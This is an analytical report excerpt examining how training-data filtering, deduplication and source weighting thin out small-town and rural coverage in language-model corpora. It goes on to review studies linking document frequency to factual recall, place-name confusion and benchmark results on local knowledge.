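Suppose the website of a farming town of 900 people has a page that announces a bridge closure and lists the council's phone numbers. To reach a training corpus, the page must first be in a web crawl, usually Common Crawl, which the Mozilla Foundation (2024) called one of the most important sources of training data since GPT-3 appeared.

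Crawlers find most pages by following links, so they can easily miss a site that few others link to. They would also miss a notice that a town council posted only in a private Facebook group. Both risks seem greater for small towns, but this is an inference. Testing it would require a list of rural websites to check against the sites in Common Crawl.

Developers have little reason to drop poorly linked sites on purpose. *DataComp-LM* (2024) divided web pages into five groups by PageRank, a score based on the links that lead to a site, and trained small models on each group. Every group, including the one with the best-linked sites, gave worse results than a random sample of all the pages.

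Many pages in the crawl contain enough information to place them on a map. In *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues (2024) sampled 119,700 pages from three crawls between 2019 and 2024. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find street addresses and coordinates, then reviewed the results by hand. They estimated that 18.7 per cent of pages contained an address or coordinates, with a margin of half a percentage point. Addresses appeared in 16.1 per cent and coordinates in 7.0 per cent, and some pages had both.

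That figure is based on street addresses, so it doesn't measure how much the crawl contains about places. It includes a shop's address in a page footer and even an invented address on "Main Street", but omits a long history of a village if the text has no street address. The study didn't divide the addresses into urban and rural, although another researcher could do so by looking them up on a map.

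### Recognising English

Developers building an English corpus use a program to estimate the probability that each page is in English, then remove pages that fall below a threshold, which varies widely. C4, an older corpus made from Common Crawl, required a probability of 0.99, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a threshold of 0.65 for a more recent open model.

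In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested four of these language programs and six quality filters on 10.3 million websites. They chose sites with an "about" page and used the owners' descriptions of themselves to work out who the owners were and where they were based. They then ran the filters on another page from the same site. They could assign a country to 63 per cent of the sites, and a manual check suggested that about 91 per cent of these labels were right.

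Pages from Asia tended to get low scores. CLD2, a language identification program, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Part of the gap came from subject matter, since 29 per cent of the Eastern Asian sites were about products and equipment, a topic that scored badly everywhere. But Asian pages still had the lowest language scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length.

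Some pages scored low as English because they mixed languages, for example by giving an English paragraph and its Chinese translation. On others, the programs mistook English for another language because it contained many names of products, people or places. A country's scores had no significant relationship with its gross domestic product, so these filters did not simply favour rich countries.

The same errors could affect rural pages. The bridge notice would probably pass, but a list of Navajo place names might not. A shop's page in both Spanish and English might also fail, and such a page would make sense in a farming town like Othello, Washington, where most residents are Hispanic. Cities have many bilingual pages too, so it isn't clear whether rural or urban areas would lose more text.

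### Rules about length and layout

The next step removes menus, advertisements and broken text, using rules simple enough to run on billions of pages. C4's developers dropped lines with fewer than four words and lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). Olmo 3's developers removed lines with too many digits, and then any page with fewer than five sentences. Their rules removed 76 per cent of the pages, and the English test removed another 2.5 per cent.

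These filters would remove the phone numbers from the bridge notice, and then the whole page if the announcement had only three sentences. A city's transport department might publish a notice long enough to keep, with a map, a diversion route and a statement from an official. But a city restaurant's menu would be removed for the same reasons as the town's phone list. The effect on the rural share depends on whether rural pages are shorter on average, which these studies did not measure.

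Lucy and colleagues applied the filtering rules from Gopher, a Google DeepMind model, to web pages from different world regions. The rules test for length, repetition, symbols and common English words. They removed 26 per cent of pages from Northern Europe, 30 per cent from Southern Asia and 31 per cent from Eastern Asia. They also removed a slightly larger share of pages by organisations than by individuals, partly because organisations wrote shorter pages. This could disadvantage a town council, but the difference was only about two percentage points.

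Most of the text these rules remove should probably be removed. In *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes newer filters, the main reason for rejection was bad formatting, such as garbled text or broken sentences. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) nevertheless warns that rules for whole documents can discard a lot of good text. Lists of banned words are especially crude. C4's filter removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. A filter like this could remove a poultry club's results because "cock", the ordinary word for a male bird, is also slang.

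### Resembling Wikipedia and the news

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell its chosen reference texts from ordinary web pages. The classifier scored each page from 0 to 1, and OpenAI treated the score as a measure of quality. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier using Wikipedia, a collection of books and OpenWebText, a set of web pages linked from popular Reddit posts. In OpenWebText, 1 per cent of the sites supplied 75 per cent of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most.

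They then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because their locations are known, whereas most web pages don't reveal where their authors live. For 968 of the schools, they used a regression to separate the effects of rurality, wealth, education and the school itself. The table shows the main results, converted to points on a 100-point scale.

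| Difference, with the other traits held constant | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| Share of adults with a degree 10 percentage points higher | +0.6 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |

The rural coefficient was −0.069 on the original scale, even with wealth and education controlled. Rural areas and poorer areas each had a disadvantage, and the two could add up. In this model, a school in an entirely rural county with half the home values and 20 percentage points fewer graduates would score about 9 points lower than its urban counterpart.

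The model explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools. When Gururangan and colleagues added the county's Republican vote share in 2016, the rural coefficient shrank to −0.021 and was no longer statistically significant. They preferred the version without politics because they thought geography and wealth were more plausible influences on students' writing than their parents' votes. That is reasonable, but rural and Republican counties overlap so much that it is impossible to tell from these data which trait matters.

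Subject and style had much larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Doubling an article's length raised the score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. A cheerful interview with a graduating student scored 0.001, while a report on the footballer Colin Kaepernick's advertisement for Nike scored 0.99. If rural students write more about their own schools and less about national news, their articles could score lower even if they write just as well as other students.

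Gururangan and colleagues also found no significant difference between the classifier's scores for reliable and unreliable news sources. The classifier could therefore accept a false story about a vaccine while rejecting a correct notice about a bridge.

School newspapers are an unusual kind of text, and all of these used the same website template. The sample probably leaves out the poorest schools, which may have no website, and some of the richest, which may build their own. Text from local businesses, churches and farmers might show a different pattern.

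Lucy and colleagues tested how other kinds of writers fare under a classifier that favours pages similar to those cited on Wikipedia. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages eliminated 25 per cent of quilters' pages, while keeping only the highest-scoring tenth preserved 30 per cent of mayors' pages. A small town may have both a quilting shop and a mayor with a website, so its share of the corpus would depend on which of them publishes more.

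### What a lower score cost under GPT-3's rule

OpenAI did not use a fixed cut-off. For each page, its program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with the parameter 9, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − s, where s was the page's score. NumPy, the software library that provides the function in OpenAI's formula, uses a version of this distribution that starts at zero. The chance that a draw exceeds x is then (1 + x)⁻⁹. Putting 1 − s in place of x gives the chance of keeping a page:

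P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

A page with a score of 1 was always kept, while a page with a score of 0 had about a 0.2 per cent chance of being kept. The table applies the school study's difference of 0.069 to three invented starting points.

| Urban score | Rural score | Urban chance | Rural chance | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.131 | 0.50% | 0.36% | 29% |
| 0.50 | 0.431 | 2.6% | 1.7% | 33% |
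| 0.90 | 0.831 | 42% | 25% | 42% |

A small difference in scores can therefore become a large difference in what reaches the corpus. The 0.069 difference does not show that GPT-3 lost 29 per cent of its rural text, because it compares average scores in entirely rural and entirely urban counties, whereas the rule applied to single pages. Two pages that both score 0.5 each have a 2.6 per cent chance of being kept. If one scores 0 and the other 1, their average score is still 0.5, but their average chance is about 50 per cent.

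Pages near the top of the scale therefore matter most. *The Pile* (2021), which describes another corpus, reports that the same rule with the parameter 9 would have kept 6 per cent of that corpus's web pages, while a page that scores 0.20 has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being kept. The actual loss of rural pages would depend on how many scored close to 1, which the school averages don't show. The classifier was also a replica of OpenAI's, and its scores may have differed from the original's.

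The loss also depends on the filter's parameter. The Pile's developers chose 3, and with that setting a fall in score from 0.20 to 0.131 would reduce a page's chance of being kept by only 11 per cent. Albalak and colleagues give GPT-3's parameter as 0.9, but this is a misprint for 9. Using 0.9 would give a calculated loss of 3 per cent for the same fall.

Strict filtering can also harm the model. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) found that models trained on text filtered very strictly by this rule did worse on test tasks than models trained on the same amount of text filtered more loosely. Developers may therefore have their own reasons to let more unusual pages through.

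### Town articles from the same template

Duplicate removal can discard a page that passed every other check. Programs often compare two pages by measuring the share of their distinct pieces of text that appears in both, as in the test on the Cebuano Wikipedia.

The bot-written Wikipedia articles about American towns are a good test of this step because they share most of their wording but describe different places. Suppose two such articles each contain 200 words, with no word repeated, and 15 of the words, such as names and population figures, differ between the towns. If the filter compares single words, the articles share 185 out of 215, or 0.86, so a filter that removes anything above 0.85 would delete one of them. If it compares runs of five words, each changed word alters five runs, as long as the changed words are well apart. The articles then share only 121 of 271 runs, or 0.45,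 and the filter keeps both.

When articles about two small towns share much of their wording, deleting one as a duplicate removes some repetition, but it also removes everything the article contained about its town. The method of removing duplicates, though unrelated to geography, could therefore determine whether a corpus keeps information about thousands of small towns. Deleting repeated sentences instead of whole pages would avoid this loss where the facts specific to a town are in separate sentences.

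The heavy losses in the Cebuano Wikipedia don't show how many English articles about American towns a typical filter would remove. For GPT-3, OpenAI compared pages by the individual words in them, and removing near-copies shrank its datasets by an average of only 10 per cent. In the German corpus, removing near-copies eliminated 49 per cent of the pages left after the earlier steps.

Removing duplicates might help some rural pages. If a small newspaper's website carries mostly national agency stories, the filter would remove many of those and leave local reports, such as those on the county fair. It could also remove many of the nearly identical pages that chain stores publish for hundreds of branches, many of them in cities. It is not known whether rural or urban text loses more overall.

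### How often the model sees each source

Training does not give all surviving pages equal weight. The table shows GPT-3's training mixture, as reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A token is a word or part of a word.

| Source | Size in billions of tokens | Share of training | Average times seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
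| Books, first collection | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books, second collection | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

GPT-3 was trained on a Wikipedia passage nearly eight times as often as on a passage in the filtered crawl. A web page that scored 0.20 had a 0.5 per cent chance of passing the filter, and pages that passed were used an average of 0.44 times in training. A Wikipedia article could therefore expect to be used about 1,500 times as often as a web page with that score.

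This makes the quality of Wikipedia's rural articles more important. The model may have been trained on a small town's article several times and never on the town's own website. The weighting helps rural places because rural America has more Wikipedia articles per resident than urban America. But it also repeats the bots' template, and it can't add local history that nobody has written into the article. WebText2, the other heavily weighted source, probably contains few pages about small towns, because it only included pages that Reddit users had linked to.

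### Filters since 2025

Developers still combine rules with classifiers, but many no longer define quality by resemblance to Wikipedia. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that keeps the tenth of the text most similar to questions in standard tests of language models. The bridge notice looks nothing like a test question, but an article on local soils might, so the change could favour textbook knowledge about the countryside over news from it. This is also an inference, because the filter's designers aimed to improve test results and did not compare places.

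The classifiers' faults may matter more than their stated purpose. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers help mainly by removing bad pages, and that the pages they keep don't necessarily resemble the good examples used to train them. Classifiers can also respond to irrelevant features such as length. If rural pages are often short, a classifier could give them low scores whatever its training examples were about.

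*Apertus* (2025), which documents an open multilingual model, shows that how a page is treated can depend on its language. For 20 widely used languages, including German, Danish and Indonesian, the developers kept the top 10 or 33 per cent of pages by quality score. For all other languages in that part of the corpus, they chose pages at random. Random selection gives a village page the same chance as a city page, so at this step a farmer who writes in a smaller language may fare better than one who writes in German. Random selection doesn't make up for how little text many of those languages have.

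Researchers have tested filters for several other kinds of bias. *QuRating* (2024) describes a method that uses a language model to rate pages on qualities such as expertise. On the AboutMe websites, the method kept a slightly more even share of pages across topics, occupations and regions than the older filters did. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examines how rebuilt versions of several quality filters treat African American Language. Many of its speakers live in the rural South and many others in large cities, so the results can't be used to compare rural and urban text.

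*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters meant to remove harmful text. A list of sexual terms flagged 99.3 per cent of the sentences in the sample that mentioned Central Americans, while a classifier flagged 8.1 per cent. The sample contained only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so these rates don't show how much of all text about Central America such filters remove. But two human readers would have kept 88.5 per cent of the flagged sentences they examined, so the filters seem to discard a lot of harmless text.

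The most detailed map of a recent corpus sorts pages by country. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses alone to try to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion pages in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open corpora. They succeeded for 26 per cent of the pages. The amount of text differed more than a hundredfold between world regions. They then grouped the pages by language and country. In a third of the groups they analysed, more than half the pages came from a single website, so what looks like a sample of a country's web may be mostly one site.

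Those labels describe pages that survived filtering. To test a filter for rural bias, researchers also need the pages it rejected and locations more precise than a country. The AboutMe websites nearly meet both needs. The software that Lucy and colleagues used to find countries also recognises towns, so a researcher could match American sites to counties and run current filters on them. Comparing similar sites, such as those of rural and urban plumbers with pages of similar length, would show whether rural pages do worse because of where they come from or because of what they contain.

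## How does thin coverage turn into weak knowledge in a language model?

A language model is more likely to recall a fact when more of its training documents contain it. It is therefore less likely to recall facts about places that few people write about, even if its corpus includes every page about them. Recent models store far more rare facts than the models of 2022 did, but still recall rare facts less reliably than common ones. Retraining experiments show that document counts are at least part of the cause of this gap, though these experiments used general facts and did not compare villages with cities.

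### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues made the link between how many training documents cover a fact and how well a model recalls it well known in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They used closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its training alone. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They could do this because the developers of the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families had published their training text. Finding the names in 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

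The largest BLOOM model has 176 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It answered about 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when there were 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000. On average, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents. If the rise was even, adding 90 documents about a fact found in 10 would improve accuracy as much as adding 9,000 about a fact found in 1,000. The same amount of new text should therefore help most for places with the least coverage.

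A town's name can appear on thousands of weather pages and in business directories without helping a model learn when the town's cannery closed. Kandpal and colleagues found that, for facts with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of mentions of the question's subject alone, or of the answer alone, no longer predicted accuracy. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern when it measured how cleanly models represented relations such as a country and its largest city. This measure had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two names appeared together, but 0.66 and 0.59 with mentions of each name counted separately.

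The document counts were rough. Of 300 supposedly relevant documents that the researchers read, 33 per cent contained enough to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something useful. People given the relevant passages did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions were not inherently harder.

To test whether a lack of relevant documents causes wrong answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the C4 corpus. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30 per cent of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It did about as well on questions that originally had few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly. The second model also trained for 30 per cent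 fewer steps, which may explain a little of the loss.

### What larger models have changed

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM models of different sizes and estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That estimate now looks far too pessimistic. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts, and the three strongest gave at least one correct answer to more than 97 per cent of them. Models gave every correct answer much less often. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so for 5 per cent of questions on average, and the best open model with more than a trillion did so for 52 per cent.

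Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and scored whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the model's size in billions of parameters, and S is the number of academic works on the topic. The function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If a topic is ten times rarer, the total falls by 0.46, and the model must be about twice as large to make up the loss. For a topic 10,000 times rarer, it must be more than 17 times as large.

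The rarest topic happened to be preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works, compared with about 1.2 million on climate change. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.43 on the rural topic and 0.90 on climate change. Smith, Shock and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic. This estimate is very rough because the formula behind it accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

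Their explanation is that a model has to store far more facts than it has separate internal dimensions, so the facts overlap. When the model retrieves one fact, the others add noise. Repetition in the training text strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less overlap and therefore less noise. A fact about a small town appears less often in the text, so its signal is weak and is among the first to be lost in the noise. The fit is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it.

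A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and the least visited fifth, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The last row is the product of the first two.

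| | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| All facts recalled | 84% | 60% |

If the model had stored every fact from the least visited pages but still recalled stored facts at the same rate, the 60 per cent would have risen only to 63, so most of the gap between rare and popular facts came from recall. Reasoning before answering raised recall by about 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

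These results are encouraging for small places with a good Wikipedia article, but they provide little evidence about facts that appear only on a council's website, because Calderon and colleagues tested nothing outside Wikipedia. Many articles about American towns also contain little beyond census figures, so a model could store an entire article and still lack most of what residents know.

### When the fact is missing

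A model with no usable facts about a place can still write fluent sentences about it. The smallest models that Smith, Shock and colleagues tested are extreme examples of this behavior. One gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book with different publication years. Another used the surname "Smith" in its references for all 24 topics. A model that has learned the wording of thousands of town articles could make up a population or founding date in the same way.

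Larger models may leave facts out instead. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 34 per cent of the facts about the least popular subjects and 47 per cent for the most popular. But its statements about the least popular subjects were slightly more often correct (69 per cent against 62). By contrast, *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) found lower accuracy for rare subjects when models wrote longer texts. GPT-5's accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.63 for rare subjects and between 0.74 and 0.88 for well-known ones. Perhaps models are less able to leave out facts they can't recall when asked for a long text.

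### When two places share a name

In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), ChatGPT read an article from a newspaper in Sarasota, Florida, and located it in Charlotte, North Carolina. With added information from a database, it answered Charlotte, Florida. Ambiguity between cities of the same name in different states arose in only about 3 per cent of cases, but a news article usually contains other clues, which a short question may lack. A model can also confuse a place with something else of the same name. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, when asked for the area of a location called Cisco, answered about the technology company.

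Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, describe such errors as a competition between associations. Their model says that the odds depend on how common each association was in training and how strongly the words of the question fit it. Applied to two towns with the same name, it gives

odds of the larger town = (mentions of larger / mentions of smaller) × (clue's frequency with larger / clue's frequency with smaller)

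Suppose the training text mentions the larger town 100 times as often as the smaller one, and a question about the smaller town includes a clue that is 20 times as common in text about that town. The odds are still 100 × 1/20, or 5 to 1, in favour of the larger town. The model may therefore answer about the larger town even if it has learned the right fact about the smaller one.

Tong and colleagues tested the effect of frequency with invented people, who could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data. They trained three models further on data in which two people shared a fact but one appeared with it more often. All three models then favoured the person who appeared with it more often, although the effect was about ten times as strong in one model as in another. The experiment used people and changed only the last few layers of each model, but frequency could have the same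 effect on towns that share a fact.

Text about a region can also be a poor guide to its geography. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, note that writers mention Sydney more often with distant Melbourne than with its own suburb of Canada Bay. They found that text encoders, which turn text into numbers for search, often matched a place name to somewhere very far away. In a search for descriptions of Australia, one encoder ranked Nelson in New Zealand above every major Australian city.

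### When a better-known place fills the gap

Some questions don't specify a place, so the model has to assume one. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) put questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" to 32 models in 12 languages. Asked in Spanish, that question has different correct answers for Spain and Mexico. The test has 44 questions and covers 49 countries or regions, which the study calls locales.

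Each locale's score is its share of the answers the models gave, divided by the share it would have if the models favoured no locale:

score = observed share / expected share

If two countries share a language and never have the same answer to a question, each country's answer should make up half of the model's responses. A model that gives the first country's answer 60 times and the second's 40 times would score 1.2 for the first country and 0.8 for the second. The actual calculation also credits an answer to every locale where it is correct.

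A locale with ten times as many speakers of the language scored about 0.19 higher on average. The logarithm of the number of speakers accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in scores, so other factors mattered too. Spain and France scored high, while Honduras, Bolivia and Haiti scored low. Australia and New Zealand also scored low, which suggests that wealth alone doesn't protect a country from being overlooked.

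Assuming that a question is about the larger country is often sensible, since more of the people who ask in that language live there, but it consistently gives people in the smaller country the wrong answer. Population can't explain all of the models' assumptions, however. In languages other than English, they included the American answer in 50 per cent of their responses, compared with the 26 per cent expected if they had favoured no locale. Even when the question named the country, American answers made up a larger share of the errors in the more accurate models than in the less accurate ones.

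Mor-Lan and colleagues compared countries that share a language, not towns, and asked mostly about national facts. Their figure of 0.19 therefore can't predict how a model will treat a town of 2,000 people compared with a city of 20,000. A model with a similar tendency could still give rural users a large city's procedure when they ask how to get a building permit without saying where they live.

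*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work on "knowledge overshadowing", in which popular facts suppress related but less popular ones. If this applies to places, adding text about a state's largest city could make answers about its small towns worse, even if the amount of text about the towns stayed the same.

### Does geographic knowledge become more even as models grow?

Larger models locate places better, but the improvement may be uneven. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) gave models of many sizes the question "Where is X in the world?" for 39,504 places. They then fitted a simple equation that predicted latitude and longitude from the internal numbers each model produced for the place name, rather than from the model's answer. The predictions improved with model size on every continent.

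The researchers found that errors became more unequal between countries and continents as models grew. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. The coefficient can rise even when errors fall in poorly covered countries. For example, if the average errors in two countries fall from 10 and 20 to 4 and 12, the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 8. The Gini coefficient still rises, because the second country's error is now three times the first's instead of twice.

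Errors were smaller for places in countries named more often in the training text, but were unrelated to a place's own population. This is compatible with *Location Not Found*, which measured models' assumptions about countries rather than their accuracy in locating individual places. Evidence of regional bias is less clear in later studies. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* found no consistent effect of region on accuracy. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) found that models did better on places whose names were easier for them to predict, but not on Western places as such. The easier names were probably more frequent in training.

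A language model's knowledge can be thin even within a famous city. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether three open models could describe the surroundings of given coordinates in Los Angeles and London. They scored each description by its similarity to the one the host had written in an Airbnb listing. In Los Angeles, none of the models beat a description picked at random from the city's listings, which scored 0.44, and in London only one model beat a random pick. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, all three scored about 0.56 at the Los Angeles locations they had trained on.

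About half of that gain probably came from learning what a typical listing sounds like, rather than from knowledge of locations. Some models received only the label of a grid square, which contains no information about neighbouring squares, yet they still scored 0.49 in parts of Los Angeles left out of the training data. Models given coordinates instead did slightly better in those areas than copying the nearest listings would have, so they had learned something about the city's layout. For a remote town, a model would have fewer nearby examples to learn from.

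### What would prove the cause

The largest developers do not publish their training corpora, so outsiders can't count how many training documents cover a topic. Researchers use substitutes such as page views, population or the number of academic works on the topic. But facts about well-known places also appear in more varied wording and in more languages than facts about obscure ones, and developers may include more questions about well-known places in later stages of training. Any of these differences could improve recall even if the number of documents were the same.

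*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined OLMo, whose developers publish both the model and its training corpus, so researchers can count how often a fact appears in the corpus instead of estimating it from other text. A fact's frequency correlated with correct recall early in training, and the correlation grew stronger as training continued. This doesn't establish that frequency causes better recall.

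In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed OLMo 2's training corpus and repeated short stretches of its training. They replaced documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, with unrelated ones. Accuracy fell on the facts the model would otherwise have just learned, but barely changed on other facts. When they moved relevant documents earlier in training, the model learned the facts sooner. But replacing the documents that mentioned both parts did not prevent all the learning, so other text also contributed.

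The same method could settle the question for places. Researchers would choose several hundred American cities and small towns with distinctive names, and the same kinds of facts about each, such as its founding year and largest employer. They would count the documents that mention both a place and one of its facts, and check a sample by hand. A simple search would not be enough, because place names can also be ordinary words, as in Godey and colleagues' example of Fully, a town in Switzerland.

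Researchers would then cut the number of documents for each randomly chosen city fact to 100, 10 or 1, and replace the removed text with unrelated text of the same length. For randomly chosen towns, they would add local newspaper reports or council records that the corpus lacks. Each version of the corpus would need several training runs, because Nadkarni and colleagues got slightly different results from identical runs.

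If document counts explain the gap, the model should be no more accurate on city facts cut to ten documents than on town facts that already had ten, and the added reports should raise its accuracy on the towns. If it still did better on cities at equal counts, something else would have to contribute, such as the repetitive wording of town articles or the lack of related pages. To test whether places with the same name compete, researchers would take another set of towns with shared names, add text about only the larger namesake, and see whether answers about the smaller one got worse.

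Short training runs would make the experiment affordable, but they couldn't show whether a model keeps the facts until the end of training. The results might also depend on model size. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, models with 6 or 7 billion parameters needed far fewer examples to represent a relation cleanly than a model with one billion. The experiment would have to cover several model sizes before anyone could use it to estimate how many pages a much larger commercial model needs to learn about a town.

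## How well do current language models know small and rural places?

Language models answer questions about pay and employers less accurately for small American cities than for large ones. There is much less evidence about rural places. LocalBench, a test of knowledge about US counties, includes 3,793 questions about rural counties, but its published results combine these with questions about cities.

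### Questions about 526 counties

LocalBench has 14,782 questions about counties in 49 states. Gao and colleagues took 6,120 of them from official statistics, 4,662 from local news articles and 4,000 from local forums on Reddit. For the statistical questions, they picked 34 measures, such as the share of cropland that farmers fertilise, and sampled 60 urban, 60 suburban and 60 rural counties. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the other questions from the articles and forum threads. Its instructions included an example question about which fungus linked to bird droppings had raised health concerns in Honolulu. A smaller model then filtered out questions that were vague, subjective or not specific to the county.

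Two of the study's 13 models are versions of the others with web search switched on. GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, graded the non-numerical answers, and its grades matched people's on 96 per cent of a sample of 200. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 2 per cent of the true figure.

| Model | Non-numerical | Non-numerical, with search | Numerical | Numerical, with search |
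|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 35.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.7% | – | 8.4% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | – | 7.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | – | 7.1% | – |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | – | 6.2% | – |
| Qwen3 (five sizes) | 22.9–28.0% | – | 2.2–6.6% | – |

The low numerical scores are weak evidence about local knowledge in the ordinary sense, because few residents could say how many one-person mining businesses their county had per 1,000 people in 2018. GPT-4o declined to answer about 60 per cent of the numerical questions and GPT-4.1 answered them all, yet both scored 6.2 per cent. If the scoring counted unanswered questions as wrong, about 16 per cent of the answers GPT-4o gave were correct, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o, the older model, may have been better at declining questions it would have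 got wrong.

Larger models did not reliably do better. The Qwen3 models with 14 billion to 235 billion parameters all scored between 27 and 28 per cent on the non-numerical questions. Gao and colleagues attributed this to the models' architecture. However, that comparison covers only one model family, and other tests have found that larger models recall more rare facts.

### What search added

The abstract of the LocalBench paper reports that search improved Gemini's score by 13.6 percentage points, but the paper's results table shows a gain of only 4.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The larger figure matches the difference between Pro with search and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. The same mix-up would explain a reported gain of 5.3 points on numerical questions, where Pro scored 12.8 per cent both with and without search.

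Search raised GPT-4.1's score on numerical questions by 9.3 points, perhaps because government agencies publish such figures in standard tables. On the other questions, search lowered its score by 11.4 points, from 47.0 to 35.6 per cent. GPT-4.1 declined to answer 7.1 per cent of these questions, but that can't account for the whole loss, since answering them all correctly would have raised its score to only 42.7 per cent. Gao and colleagues suggested that the model was poor at telling good local sources from bad ones, but they did not test this directly.

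### The missing rural score

The paper does not report accuracy separately for rural and urban counties in either the main text or the appendices. Gao and colleagues wrote that models neglect rural communities, but they supported this with earlier research, not their own results.

A large rural gap could easily go unnoticed in the overall scores. Suppose a model correctly answered 60 per cent of the questions about urban and suburban counties but only 40 per cent of those about rural counties. About a quarter of LocalBench's questions concern rural counties, so the model's overall score would be 55 per cent.

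Researchers could look for such a gap by rerunning the published questions and sorting the answers by county. Excluding the official statistics, which cover the three groups equally, leaves about 1,750 rural and 4,780 urban questions. If the questions were independent, that would be enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points. Because many questions are about the same county, the smallest detectable difference would be somewhat larger.

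Even that comparison would leave out many rural people, because LocalBench counts farming villages in metropolitan counties as urban.

### Small cities

The clearest evidence on how models' knowledge varies with place size comes from older models and covers only metropolitan areas. In *Big City Bias*, Campanella and van der Goot (2024) identified 384 US metropolitan areas and asked five models about each. The models estimated salaries for nurses, software engineers and warehouse workers, how many people each area's largest employers employed there, and driving times between random points near its centre. The researchers compared the answers with data from the job site Indeed, a data company and Google Maps.

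GPT-4 had the smallest typical error on all three tasks, but it did much worse on the smallest areas than on the largest:

| Task | Average error, 10 largest areas | Average error, 10 smallest areas |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 13.2% | 23.4% |
| Number of employees | 68.6% | 244.2% |
| Driving times | 56.5% | 232.8% |

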